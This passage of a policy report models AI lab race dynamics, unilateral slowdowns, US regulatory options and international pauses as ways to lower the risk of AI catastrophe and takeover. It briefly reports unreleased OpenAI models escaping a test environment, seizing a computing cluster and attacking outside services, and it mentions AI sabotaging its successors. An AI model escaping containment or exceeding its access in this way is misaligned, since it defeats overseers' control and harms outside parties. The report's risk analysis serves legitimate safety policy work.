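| What the labs respond to | Lowest V at which they accept a month's delay | Research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and a third of their own danger (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| The prize, and all of their own danger | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
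| No contest, and a third of their own danger | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| No contest, and all of the danger (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

As the table shows, the contest accounts for 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it ends before labs count all the danger they create, and 39% if it ends afterward. Its share varies because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives triple weight to every private reason for hurrying, so the prize adds 7.5% to the threshold instead of 2.5%. Ending the contest first removes that 7.5% and lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 points. If labs already count all the danger, the contest adds only 2.5%, and ending it removes the last 27 points.

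The second row also shows that even if all three labs' leaders cared about the whole danger from their own research, the risk would still be 33% as long as they also wanted to win.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one lab at a lower research share and lets its two rivals choose their best response. The third column below is this report's own calculation from Gan's figures. It keeps the rivals at 50% to show how much of the effect comes from the restrained lab itself.

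| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share after responding | Risk if rivals stay at 50% | Risk after rivals respond | Risk if all three labs do the same | One lab's part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 66.5% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, of which each of the three labs contributes 0.462. If one lab almost stops, its contribution falls to about 0.02, which lowers the total to 0.944 and the probability to 61%. About 14 of the 18 points therefore come from the lab's own restraint and about 4 from its rivals. The lab's own 14 points are close to the 14.7 in the earlier example, where one of three labs became perfectly safe.

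The rivals could also respond in the opposite way. When one lab slows down, each rival's chance of winning rises. With one competitor fewer, each rival gains more from a head start over the other, which encourages it to speed up, but it also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages it to slow down. If the first lab slows down slightly, the rivals also slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N−2). With three labs, the prize must be more than three times B. In Gan's baseline it is exactly three times B, so the rivals ignore a small slowdown and slow down only in response to a large one. If the prize were smaller, a small slowdown would make them speed up. With only two labs, the rival always slows down.

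A lab that almost stops finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. Everyone's chance of survival rises from 25% to 43%, but the lab's own expected payoff falls by about a fifth, by a rough calculation from Gan's rounded figures. A cut to 10% research lowers the risk by 7 percentage points and changes the lab's payoff by no more than about 3%. A company near its most profitable speed can apparently slow down quite a lot before the loss becomes serious, at least in a model that ignores investors, staff and revenue during the takeoff period.

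These effects are smaller than the forecasters' estimates for a careful leading lab. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its research arrives four months later, which may use up its whole lead, and lowers the risk by only about 2.7 points if its rivals don't react. Lifland estimated that moving from Plan D to Plan C, in which the leading lab slows down, would lower the risk by 15 points, and Greenblatt estimated 25. Part of the difference is that the forecasters treat the leader's system as decisive, while Gan assumes each lab creates a third of the danger. But even if the leader created all the danger, a four-month delay would lower the risk by only about 9 points in Gan's model. The forecasters must therefore believe that a careful lab would use the time much better than Gan's labs do, or that it would be safer for other reasons.

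### What changes with other inputs

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75%, the 40% and the number of labs from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Most of the other figures, such as the size of the prize and the share of danger that falls late, are Gan's own assumptions. The results are sensitive to some of these assumptions. If a head start were half as useful for winning the prize, the labs would choose 8% research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as useful, they would choose 95% and the risk would be 81%.

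The starting risk matters most for the size of one lab's effect. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% risk at full speed.

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Gap between racing and a common rule | 69 points | 21 points |
| Value of a month for racing labs | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
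| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Reduction if one lab almost stops and rivals don't react | 14 points | 6.5 points |

The last row again comes from adding up the labs' hazards. The model in this form doesn't work for full-speed risks below about 12%, because the value of a month is then so low that labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize, and no value of κ brings that share down to 50%. Someone who holds the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% therefore can't use the race model, but can still use the hazard formula. By that formula, a lab responsible for a third of the danger could remove at most about 1.6 percentage points of risk if its rivals didn't react.

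The largest figures also depend on a long extrapolation. If a lab cuts research to 0.06%, the takeoff period lasts 69 months. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same rate throughout, which cuts the hazard almost 400-fold by the end. But the forecasters estimated only what a safety regime would achieve, which Gan treats as a one-year pause, and nobody knows whether the sixth year of research would be as useful as the first. The results for a lab that cuts research to 5% or 10% depend less on this extrapolation, because the lab finishes within three years.

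### Spending more on safety

A lab could also keep its speed and spend more on safety. The race model fixes each lab's safety share, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper by the same economist, lets it vary. It considers a single lab under a regulator who wants the lowest possible risk but limits how much the lab's customers lose. In the main case, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

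If the lab uses this sacrifice to raise its safety share from 5% to a constant 14.8%, the risk falls from 75% to 58% without delaying any new capability. It falls to 51%, also without delay, if the lab spends most of the extra computing power early. The best schedule starts by putting more than a third of all computing power into safety research and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger, and diverting computing power early takes little away from customers because the lab still has few chips and weak models. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

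These gains look impressive for a modest sacrifice, partly because the baseline spends so little on safety. But they grow more slowly than the spending does. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning about safety by only a fifth, because Gan assumes that half of this learning requires no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns.

Real spending may be lower than the baseline. According to Gan, Anthropic used best-effort labels to estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. The estimate excludes computing the company uses for anything other than research.

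The extra computing power can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research removes 25% more hazard per unit, because the slower pace also gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it delays the finished system customers are waiting for. At the main budget, the choice changes risk by less than one percentage point under the best schedules. It matters more for a lab that already uses most of its computing power for research, since a cut there causes little delay. If research's share is above about 64%, the lab loses less by taking the computing power from research, however much customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research alone may still be below 64%.

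The paper's model includes no rival labs, so its headline figures are misleading as estimates of what one company can do. Suppose one of three equal labs follows the best schedule and keeps what it learns to itself. Its own cumulative hazard falls from 0.462 to 0.238, and the total risk falls from 75% to about 69%. If it publishes everything and the other two labs use it just as well, the total risk falls to 51%. Sharing would therefore quadruple the reduction, from about 6 percentage points to 24. With a starting risk of 25%, the reduction is about 4 points without sharing and 11 with it.

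Rivals who receive better safety methods may respond by going faster. In the race model, making safety research 25% more productive at every lab would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if no lab changed its speed. But the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tests, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

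If the danger persisted after the takeoff period at the level it had reached, and fell only as safety knowledge grew, the risk would be 99.98% at full speed and still about 99% with the higher constant safety share. Safety spending during the takeoff period helps greatly only if it leads to systems that stay under control.

### Whether a safety-minded lab at the frontier helps

The value of sharing is the main argument for a company such as Anthropic, which says that it builds powerful AI to make it safer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can publish safety methods that others adopt and attract talented people who want to work responsibly. He describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice had made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always took more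 interest in that practice. Anthropic intended this "Race to the Top" to make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist.

Amodei also admits that while the strategy works better for the leading company, a company that leads speeds up everyone else. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy despite many mistakes. But a founder's account of his own influence is weak evidence, and rival labs may have had other reasons to adopt the same practices.

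Some critics think Anthropic's position undermines its claims. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and thinks that taking Amodei's warnings seriously means giving him less power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that by November 2026 Anthropic also faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

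The race model gives a rough idea of how much an additional lab raises the risk of catastrophe. When there are more labs, each has more rivals to beat and considers a smaller share of the danger in its decisions, so all of them race harder.

| Number of labs | V needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

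A third lab that behaves like the others therefore raises the risk by 22 percentage points, and a fourth by another 6. These increases come entirely from labs racing faster, because Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab added its own hazard instead, its rivals might slow down somewhat, but the total risk would still rise with each added lab, up to five.

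The figure for four labs is the least believable. A research share of 95%, with 5% for safety, leaves nothing for customers. The labs in Gan's model accept this because revenue during the takeoff period doesn't count towards their payoff. Real labs need revenue from customers to pay for chips, so a fourth competitor would probably speed up the race by less than the model predicts.

A safety-minded lab that joins two others speeds up the race, so to justify joining, its work has to reduce the risk by more than the faster race increases it. If its entry raises the risk from 53% to 75%, it would have to cut the cumulative hazard from all the labs by about 46% to bring the risk back to 53%, even if nobody used the safer methods to go faster. A lab that joined three others would need a cut of about a sixth. Cuts this large would be hard for one company to achieve through its research and example,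 but possible if it finds an alignment method that every lab can use.

The standard is much lower if another company would otherwise have taken the safety-minded lab's place, because the lab then only has to be more careful than that company. For a lab that already exists, it is more useful to ask what it should do now, and it has options besides racing and closing.

### Whether a lab will slow down alone

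The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a more conditional policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

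The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that can replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
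- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when racing is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that the company had broken its word, and some of them now regard all labs' safety commitments as worthless. Defenders of the change reply that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

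Gan's model only partly supports Anthropic's reasoning. In the model, acting alone achieves much less than a common rule, but a lab that almost stops still lowers the risk by 18 points. The world would become less safe only if the lab's withdrawal made its rivals' systems about two thirds more dangerous than Gan calculates, for instance because the rivals had depended on its research or example. This can't be tested in the model because each lab learns about safety separately, and a lab that stops capability research keeps learning. Anthropic could be right that researchers need access to the most capable models to study them properly, but it would need evidence that the effect of withdrawing is that large.

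Anthropic has since slowed down slightly on its own. In November 2026 it postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company did this to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and related projects.

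If the six-week delay made one of Gan's three labs reach the end of the takeoff period six weeks later, it would lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.038 and the risk from 75% to about 74%. With a starting risk of 25%, the reduction would be about 0.6 percentage points. These are large effects for one company's decision, but the estimates are probably too high, because other research can continue while pretraining is delayed and the lab may catch up later. They also assume that the dangerous period has begun or that the delay will carry over into it.

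Anthropic's share price jumped on the news, as Nolan reports. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it fits the calculation above, in which a lab can slow down moderately and lose almost nothing. Longer delays are harder. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as adding that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

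In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is several times longer than the lead he describes over other American labs. Anthropic committed to take only the first of his three proposed steps by itself, which was to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The second step included limits on the speed of development, and he wanted labs in democratic countries to coordinate on it, with government support. Anthropic, like OpenAI, therefore wants governments involved in setting the pace of AI.

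## What one government can change by itself

A national government can slow every lab on its territory at once, so none of them loses ground to a domestic competitor, as a lab that slowed down alone would. But it can't slow labs abroad, so how much it can reduce the risk depends largely on how far ahead its own labs are. The United States can do the most, because it has the leading companies and they could slow down for a while without being overtaken.

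In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that American regulation could cut the risk of an irreversible AI takeover by about 35 percentage points, from 75% to about 40%, while keeping the country ahead of China. Like most estimated reductions this large, this one starts from a very high risk. The same proportional cut in the cumulative hazard would lower a 25% risk to 10%, and a 5% risk to a little under 2%.

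### Four ways to slow American labs

The project proposes four kinds of rule and would start with the simplest. It calls for strict limits once AI can automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits should start sooner, but they all want the government to try out moderate ones now.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The project sees this as a stopgap. A government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. This would stop the danger from training stronger systems, but not the danger from systems already in use. Companies could still stockpile data for later training, and their engineers could still find more efficient ways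 to run existing models.

A more lasting rule would set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Regulators can't reliably tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would then be paying for work that benefits all its competitors. But companies might keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

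Both minimums matter. If the government required 25% for safety and set no minimum for customers, the labs in Gan's race model would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. With both minimums, 5% would go directly to capability research, and the AI Futures Project assumes that spillovers from safety work would add the equivalent of another 5%, for a total of 10%. In Gan's equations, these shares give a takeoff of about 28 months and a risk of about 19%. The same research share with ordinary safety spending gives a risk of 52%. The 19% is probably too low, because it depends on assuming that published safety research is as useful as private research and that a fivefold rise in safety spending makes safety knowledge grow 62% faster, which nobody has measured.

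The third option would let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a much weaker version of this rule. The faster AI is improving, the further a nine-month-old model lags behind the newest one, so the rule slows progress most during a rapid takeoff. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should object less, because if they are right, the rule would change little. It would also delay when an AI capable of sabotage could shape its successor. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The project recommends choosing either this rule or the compute minimums.

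The last option is a cap on assessed risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would set a limit on it. A company could meet the limit by slowing down, withdrawing a misaligned model, monitoring its systems more closely or using safer, less efficient methods. It could go faster if the evidence showed this was safe. The project considers a well-run cap the best of the four options, but a cap is also the easiest to run badly. Companies would press the assessors for favourable ratings. A hostile government could also use a subjective rating to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute minimum treats every company alike.

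### Checking the 75%-to-40% example

The project illustrates the cap with a hypothetical case of three companies and a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed. In that case, a total risk of 40% allows each company a risk of roughly 1% a month. The project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

A 40% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.511. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, so each company may add 0.95% a month, which agrees with the project's figure. But the takeoff lasts 18 months only if nobody slows down. If the cap makes it last a year longer, there are 90 company-months.

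| Length of takeoff | Monthly limit per company for a 40% total | Total risk at 1% per company per month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.95% | 42% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 59% |

A 1% monthly limit that slowed the companies down could therefore allow a total risk of 59%, a reduction of 16 percentage points instead of 35. A regulator could avoid this by setting a risk budget for the whole period, or by lowering the monthly limit as the expected takeoff gets longer.

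A flat limit is also poorly suited to a danger that rises over time. In Gan's version of a full-speed takeoff, each company's hazard averages about 0.8% a month for the first 15 months and 11.6% for the last three. A limit of 1% a month would hardly affect the early period, then require each company to cut its hazard more than tenfold. The AI Futures Project suggests a higher maximum because the danger may come late.

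Even a 1% limit is very lenient by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Spread over the hours of a month, the proposed limit allows an hourly risk about 14,000 times as high, for a far worse outcome.

### Why the race model doesn't confirm the estimate

Gan calculated the effect of a common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months. The best such rule limits research to 7.7% of computing power, stretches the takeoff to 30 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 47%. If the takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, the risk under such a rule is 43%.

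These figures don't independently support the 40%, because Gan took the model's main inputs from the AI Futures Project's example and tuned the model so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to exactly 40%. A different kind of 12-month delay was bound to give a similar answer, even if the 40% was badly wrong.

The seven-point gap between the two results comes from how the labs spend the year. A pause at the start gives safety researchers all 12 months before the labs build anything more dangerous. Under a constant limit on research, the extra time accumulates gradually. A lab held to 7.7% starts at 39% of its full speed but is back to about 78% by the end because its stock of chips keeps growing.

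The AI Futures Project dislikes constant limits for this reason. It wants most of the extra time late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can do more of the safety research. In Gan's model, early time is more valuable because researchers learn as much in a month at the start as in a month at the end, and what they learn early protects against everything that follows. The choice between an early pause and a late one depends on how much safety research needs the most capable models, and neither source has evidence that settles that question.

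### How long the American lead lasts

The AI Futures Project puts China's raw lag at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Catching up would take longer than the raw lag because Chinese companies would have no new American models or algorithms to copy. The 12-month limit in Gan's calculation is only as reliable as the one-year estimate. The next table shows what shorter delays would achieve. Gan calculated the 47%, and the other entries come from the same equations.

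| Delay the US can afford | Risk, starting from 75% | Starting from 25% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| 4 months | 66% | 20% | 3.9% |
| 8 months | 57% | 16% | 3.1% |
| 12 months | 47% | 12% | 2.3% |

Each month of usable lead lowers the risk by a little over two percentage points if the starting risk is 75%, about one point if it is 25%, and a fifth of a point if it is 5%. If Chinese labs have more good ideas of their own than the project thinks, the US has fewer usable months of lead.

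Theft could shrink the lead much further. American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign state, so a race to superhuman AI might end with China obtaining the same system almost immediately. In that case, going faster would preserve little of the lead. The project suggests companies could even increase their lead at the most important stage by holding back capabilities while they improve security.

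Chip controls work more slowly, by limiting how fast Chinese labs can advance without American help. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to close gaps in these controls and restrict sales of the machines that make chips. It also wants the government to help companies resist distillation and to develop security standards for model weights. It says a longer lead would give more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. But in Gan's model, that time helps only if the labs use it to slow down. Three more months of lead would lower a 75% risk by about seven percentage points under a rule that used the time to slow down, but would not lower it at all if American labs kept racing each other.

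The table also leaves out any danger from Chinese systems. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese labs together add as much hazard as one of the three American labs, and that American rules don't affect them. The total risk at full speed is then 84%, and a 12-month delay lowers it to 67%. That is a reduction of 18 points, compared with 28 in the table. The difference between the two reductions would be smaller if the Americans finished first and used a trustworthy AI to guard against later systems.

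It is also uncertain when a government should use the lead to slow down. Slowing down early could use it up before the most dangerous stage, though it would give officials practice and companies time to improve security. A government that waits may change its mind, or companies may pass the milestone it was waiting for before everyone agrees they have reached it.

### Objections to slowing down at home

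The most common objection to domestic limits is that they would give China the lead in AI. The AI Futures Project replies that China might adopt similar limits for its own safety, and that the US could speed up again if Chinese companies came too close to catching up.

The second reply depends on knowing how close Chinese AI companies are. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to devote more effort to tracking them, partly to give warning of imminent dangers. The US would lose its lead if the warning came too late, and even with a timely warning, American labs might have to race through the last and most dangerous months. Slowing down earlier could still have helped, because the labs would keep what they had learned. In fact, the pause behind Gan's 40% ends with a return to full speed. People who think extra time is worth the most in the late months should expect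 less from such a slowdown.

A second objection is that slowing AI delays medicines, economic growth and other benefits. The Institute for Progress takes this seriously and proposes slowing AI only under certain conditions. Officials would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks, and would act only if companies crossed them. They would then encourage companies to move staff and chips to safety research, to protecting society against misuse, or to spreading existing AI more widely. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The institute also argues that a government without a plan might respond to a frightening accident with a cruder measure, such as banning new data centres.

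Limits on research can give customers more computing power. In Gan's baseline, customers receive 45% of it, and requiring that they get at least 70% would increase their supply by more than half. But they would use it to run less advanced models, and Gan notes that the shift doesn't by itself prove they would be better off. A business that has barely begun to use today's AI might gain, while a patient who needs a drug that only a later model could discover would wait longer for it.

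The two organisations disagree most about what to do now. The AI Futures Project wants trials in which companies use 5–20% of their computing power for published safety research. The Institute for Progress doesn't think moving resources away from automating AI research is justified yet, and says the case for serious risk rests largely on qualitative arguments. It recommends preparation that would be useful even if the danger proved small, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

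### What American law limits now

The main American laws on frontier AI concern disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require companies to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. Neither law requires companies to disclose how much of their own research they have automated.

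In July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. According to the Institute for Progress, neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Bills before Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that prove able to speed up AI research substantially. These provisions would help a government decide when to slow development, but reporting alone wouldn't limit the danger.

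Federal policy also relies on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't mention the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, and that making its commitments law wouldn't either, because each lab would still gain as much from arriving early. Better audits could still make the labs safer at any given speed.

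The 35-point reduction therefore depends on powers the US government hasn't used. The AI Futures Project thinks some of its proposals might need an act of Congress.

### What other governments could do alone

China can change the risk by making its own labs safer and by changing how much time the US thinks it has. If it advanced quickly enough to cut the usable American lead from 12 months to four, the US would lose up to 19 percentage points of possible risk reduction, starting from 75%. If China slowed down, American labs could take longer, but the immediate danger from their systems would fall only if they did. The AI Futures Project proposes tightening the American risk limit when China regulates and relaxing it when China speeds up, which could make a Chinese government decision matter about as much as an American one.

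The European Union has less direct influence because the leading labs are elsewhere. It can set conditions for selling AI to Europeans, and a company may find it easier to meet them everywhere than to build a separate product. But much of the danger in these scenarios comes from models that labs use for their own research, sometimes before anyone can buy them, and a rule about sales doesn't stop an American lab from training such a model at home. Europe would have a larger effect if the US copied its rules, but the decisive choice would then be the American government's.

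Google DeepMind is based in Britain, so the British government might be able to restrain part of one frontier lab. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab lowers the risk by 7 to 18 points, depending on how much the lab slows down. Both figures are upper limits for Britain, because Google could move the work to the United States.

A state in the chip supply chain can affect every lab at once. The Netherlands could stop exports of the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan could stop exports of chips. In Gan's model, if computing power stopped growing at the start of the takeoff and the labs divided it as before, the takeoff would last about 32 months and the risk would fall from 75% to about 63%. This is less than half the reduction from the 30-month domestic rule. A chip shortage slows the final stages most, so labs run their most dangerous systems for longer, while a limit on research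 adds more of the extra time early in the takeoff.

A real embargo would also take time to work. Stopping shipments of lithography machines would affect factories that don't exist yet, and the chips already in data centres would keep running after chip deliveries stopped. Either government would face enormous pressure from larger countries. Controls aimed at one country are more likely, but they reduce the risk only if the country that gains a longer lead uses it to slow down.

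### What a government should pay

Economists have estimated how much a government should spend to reduce the risk, but they have had to assume how much risk the spending would remove.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. To support this, they imagine an enormous number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and judge that the package would prevent such a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

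The reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. That is worth $646 billion at $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, and with a steep discount for future benefits. The package therefore passes the kind of test that American agencies apply to safety rules, even if the test gives no weight to foreigners and future generations.

AI accounts for at most about $10 billion of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the risk reduction it provides. But they value each basis point of reduction at about $65 billion, so spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only 0.15 basis points. Valuations like this are designed for small risks, however. By the same method, a 12-month delay that lowers the risk from 5% to 2.3% would be worth about $17 trillion, or roughly 60% of a year's American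 GDP.

Jones is more pessimistic about how much risk money can remove, yet arrives at much larger spending figures. In the baseline of the March 2025 draft, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, half of that risk is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the US, that costs more than $1 trillion per basis point of risk removed, about 10,000 times the price on Impact List. Across ten million runs with different inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of the runs it was zero.

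The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. At Jones's value of $10 million a life, cutting each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods. With the same unit for both, the best spending at a 1% risk is zero. At a 5% risk it is about 8% of GDP a year, with the other assumptions unchanged. The average from the random runs is probably too high as well. AI safety spending would still be an excellent public investment at a 1% risk if it worked even a hundredth as well as Impact List assumes.

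Growiec and Prettner (2026) give the highest figures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculate that society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They assume that the payment removes the risk entirely, so the figure measures how bad extinction would be, not what safety research can achieve. It is also less extreme than it sounds, because AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year in this scenario, and consumption cut to an eighth would return to its starting level in about seven years.

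Their results depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If it loses value slowly, as the 87.5% figure assumes, society should accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for 30% growth. If it loses value faster, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, society should refuse any chance above 0.28%.

Under the milder valuation, the same equations imply that postponing 30% growth by a year is about as bad as losing a quarter of consumption in every future year. A one-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1.3 percentage points. By Gan's equations, a 12-month delay lowers the risk by that much if the starting risk is above about 2.5%. Under the stronger valuation, a far smaller reduction would justify the same delay.

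## What agreements among labs or among states can change

A country that slows its own labs has to speed up again before a rival overtakes it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could slow down for about a year before reaching that point. If the rival slows down too, neither country loses ground, and the slowdown can last several years.

To compare the two cases, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to the takeoff model from the previous sections. This follower starts six months behind the leader, learns about safety half as fast, and gets most of its early progress by copying. During a pause, the leader's labs stop capability research and use the freed computing power for safety research.

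| | Starting from 75% | Starting from 25% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80% | 28% | 6% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | 6% | 1.2% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Gan calculated the figures that start from 75%, and the others come from reducing every cumulative hazard in proportion. Without a pause, the risk is higher than the starting figure because the follower adds some danger.

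In a one-year pause, the follower's cooperation lowers the risk by only two percentage points, from 29% to 27%. Most of the benefit of an agreement comes in the second year, when a leader pausing alone would already have lost its lead.

These results are far more hopeful than Lifland's estimate of 28% for Plan A, partly because Gan assumes that both countries comply and that the danger ends as soon as one of them completes the takeoff period. If the follower's systems stay dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, a 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79%, compared with 99% for a race. The follower still builds very capable AI and knows less about how to control it. An agreement might therefore have to require countries to share safety methods as well as pause. Under the same assumption, the risk is 94% if the leader pauses alone, but falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of what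 the leader learns.

An agreement can also prevent domestic rules from backfiring. If the follower races, the monthly risk cap that Gan tested raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and a rule that limits research to older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally powerful systems with less safety knowledge. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the risk to 41%. The AI Futures Project's preferred domestic rule, a cap on assessed risk, may therefore be a poor choice unless China slows down too.

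Countries that stay outside an agreement limit how long it can last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, while the AI Futures Project puts it at about a year. They think a pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up. Because one careless outsider can cause the catastrophe, each new member tends to lower the risk by more than the one before.

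### What the voluntary pledges require

People and companies signed three well-known statements about AI safety in the second half of 2026. None of the statements limits how fast anyone develops AI.

| Statement | Who signed | What the signatories promised |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier, July | Employees of frontier AI companies | Nothing; they asked the US government to act |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight and regular meetings on standards |
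| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

The employees' letter had 1,386 signatures by mid-September, up from the 1,171 mentioned earlier. It shows that many people inside the industry want tools for slowing down, but it doesn't bind their employers. The signatories are also asking only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and somebody would still have to decide to use them.

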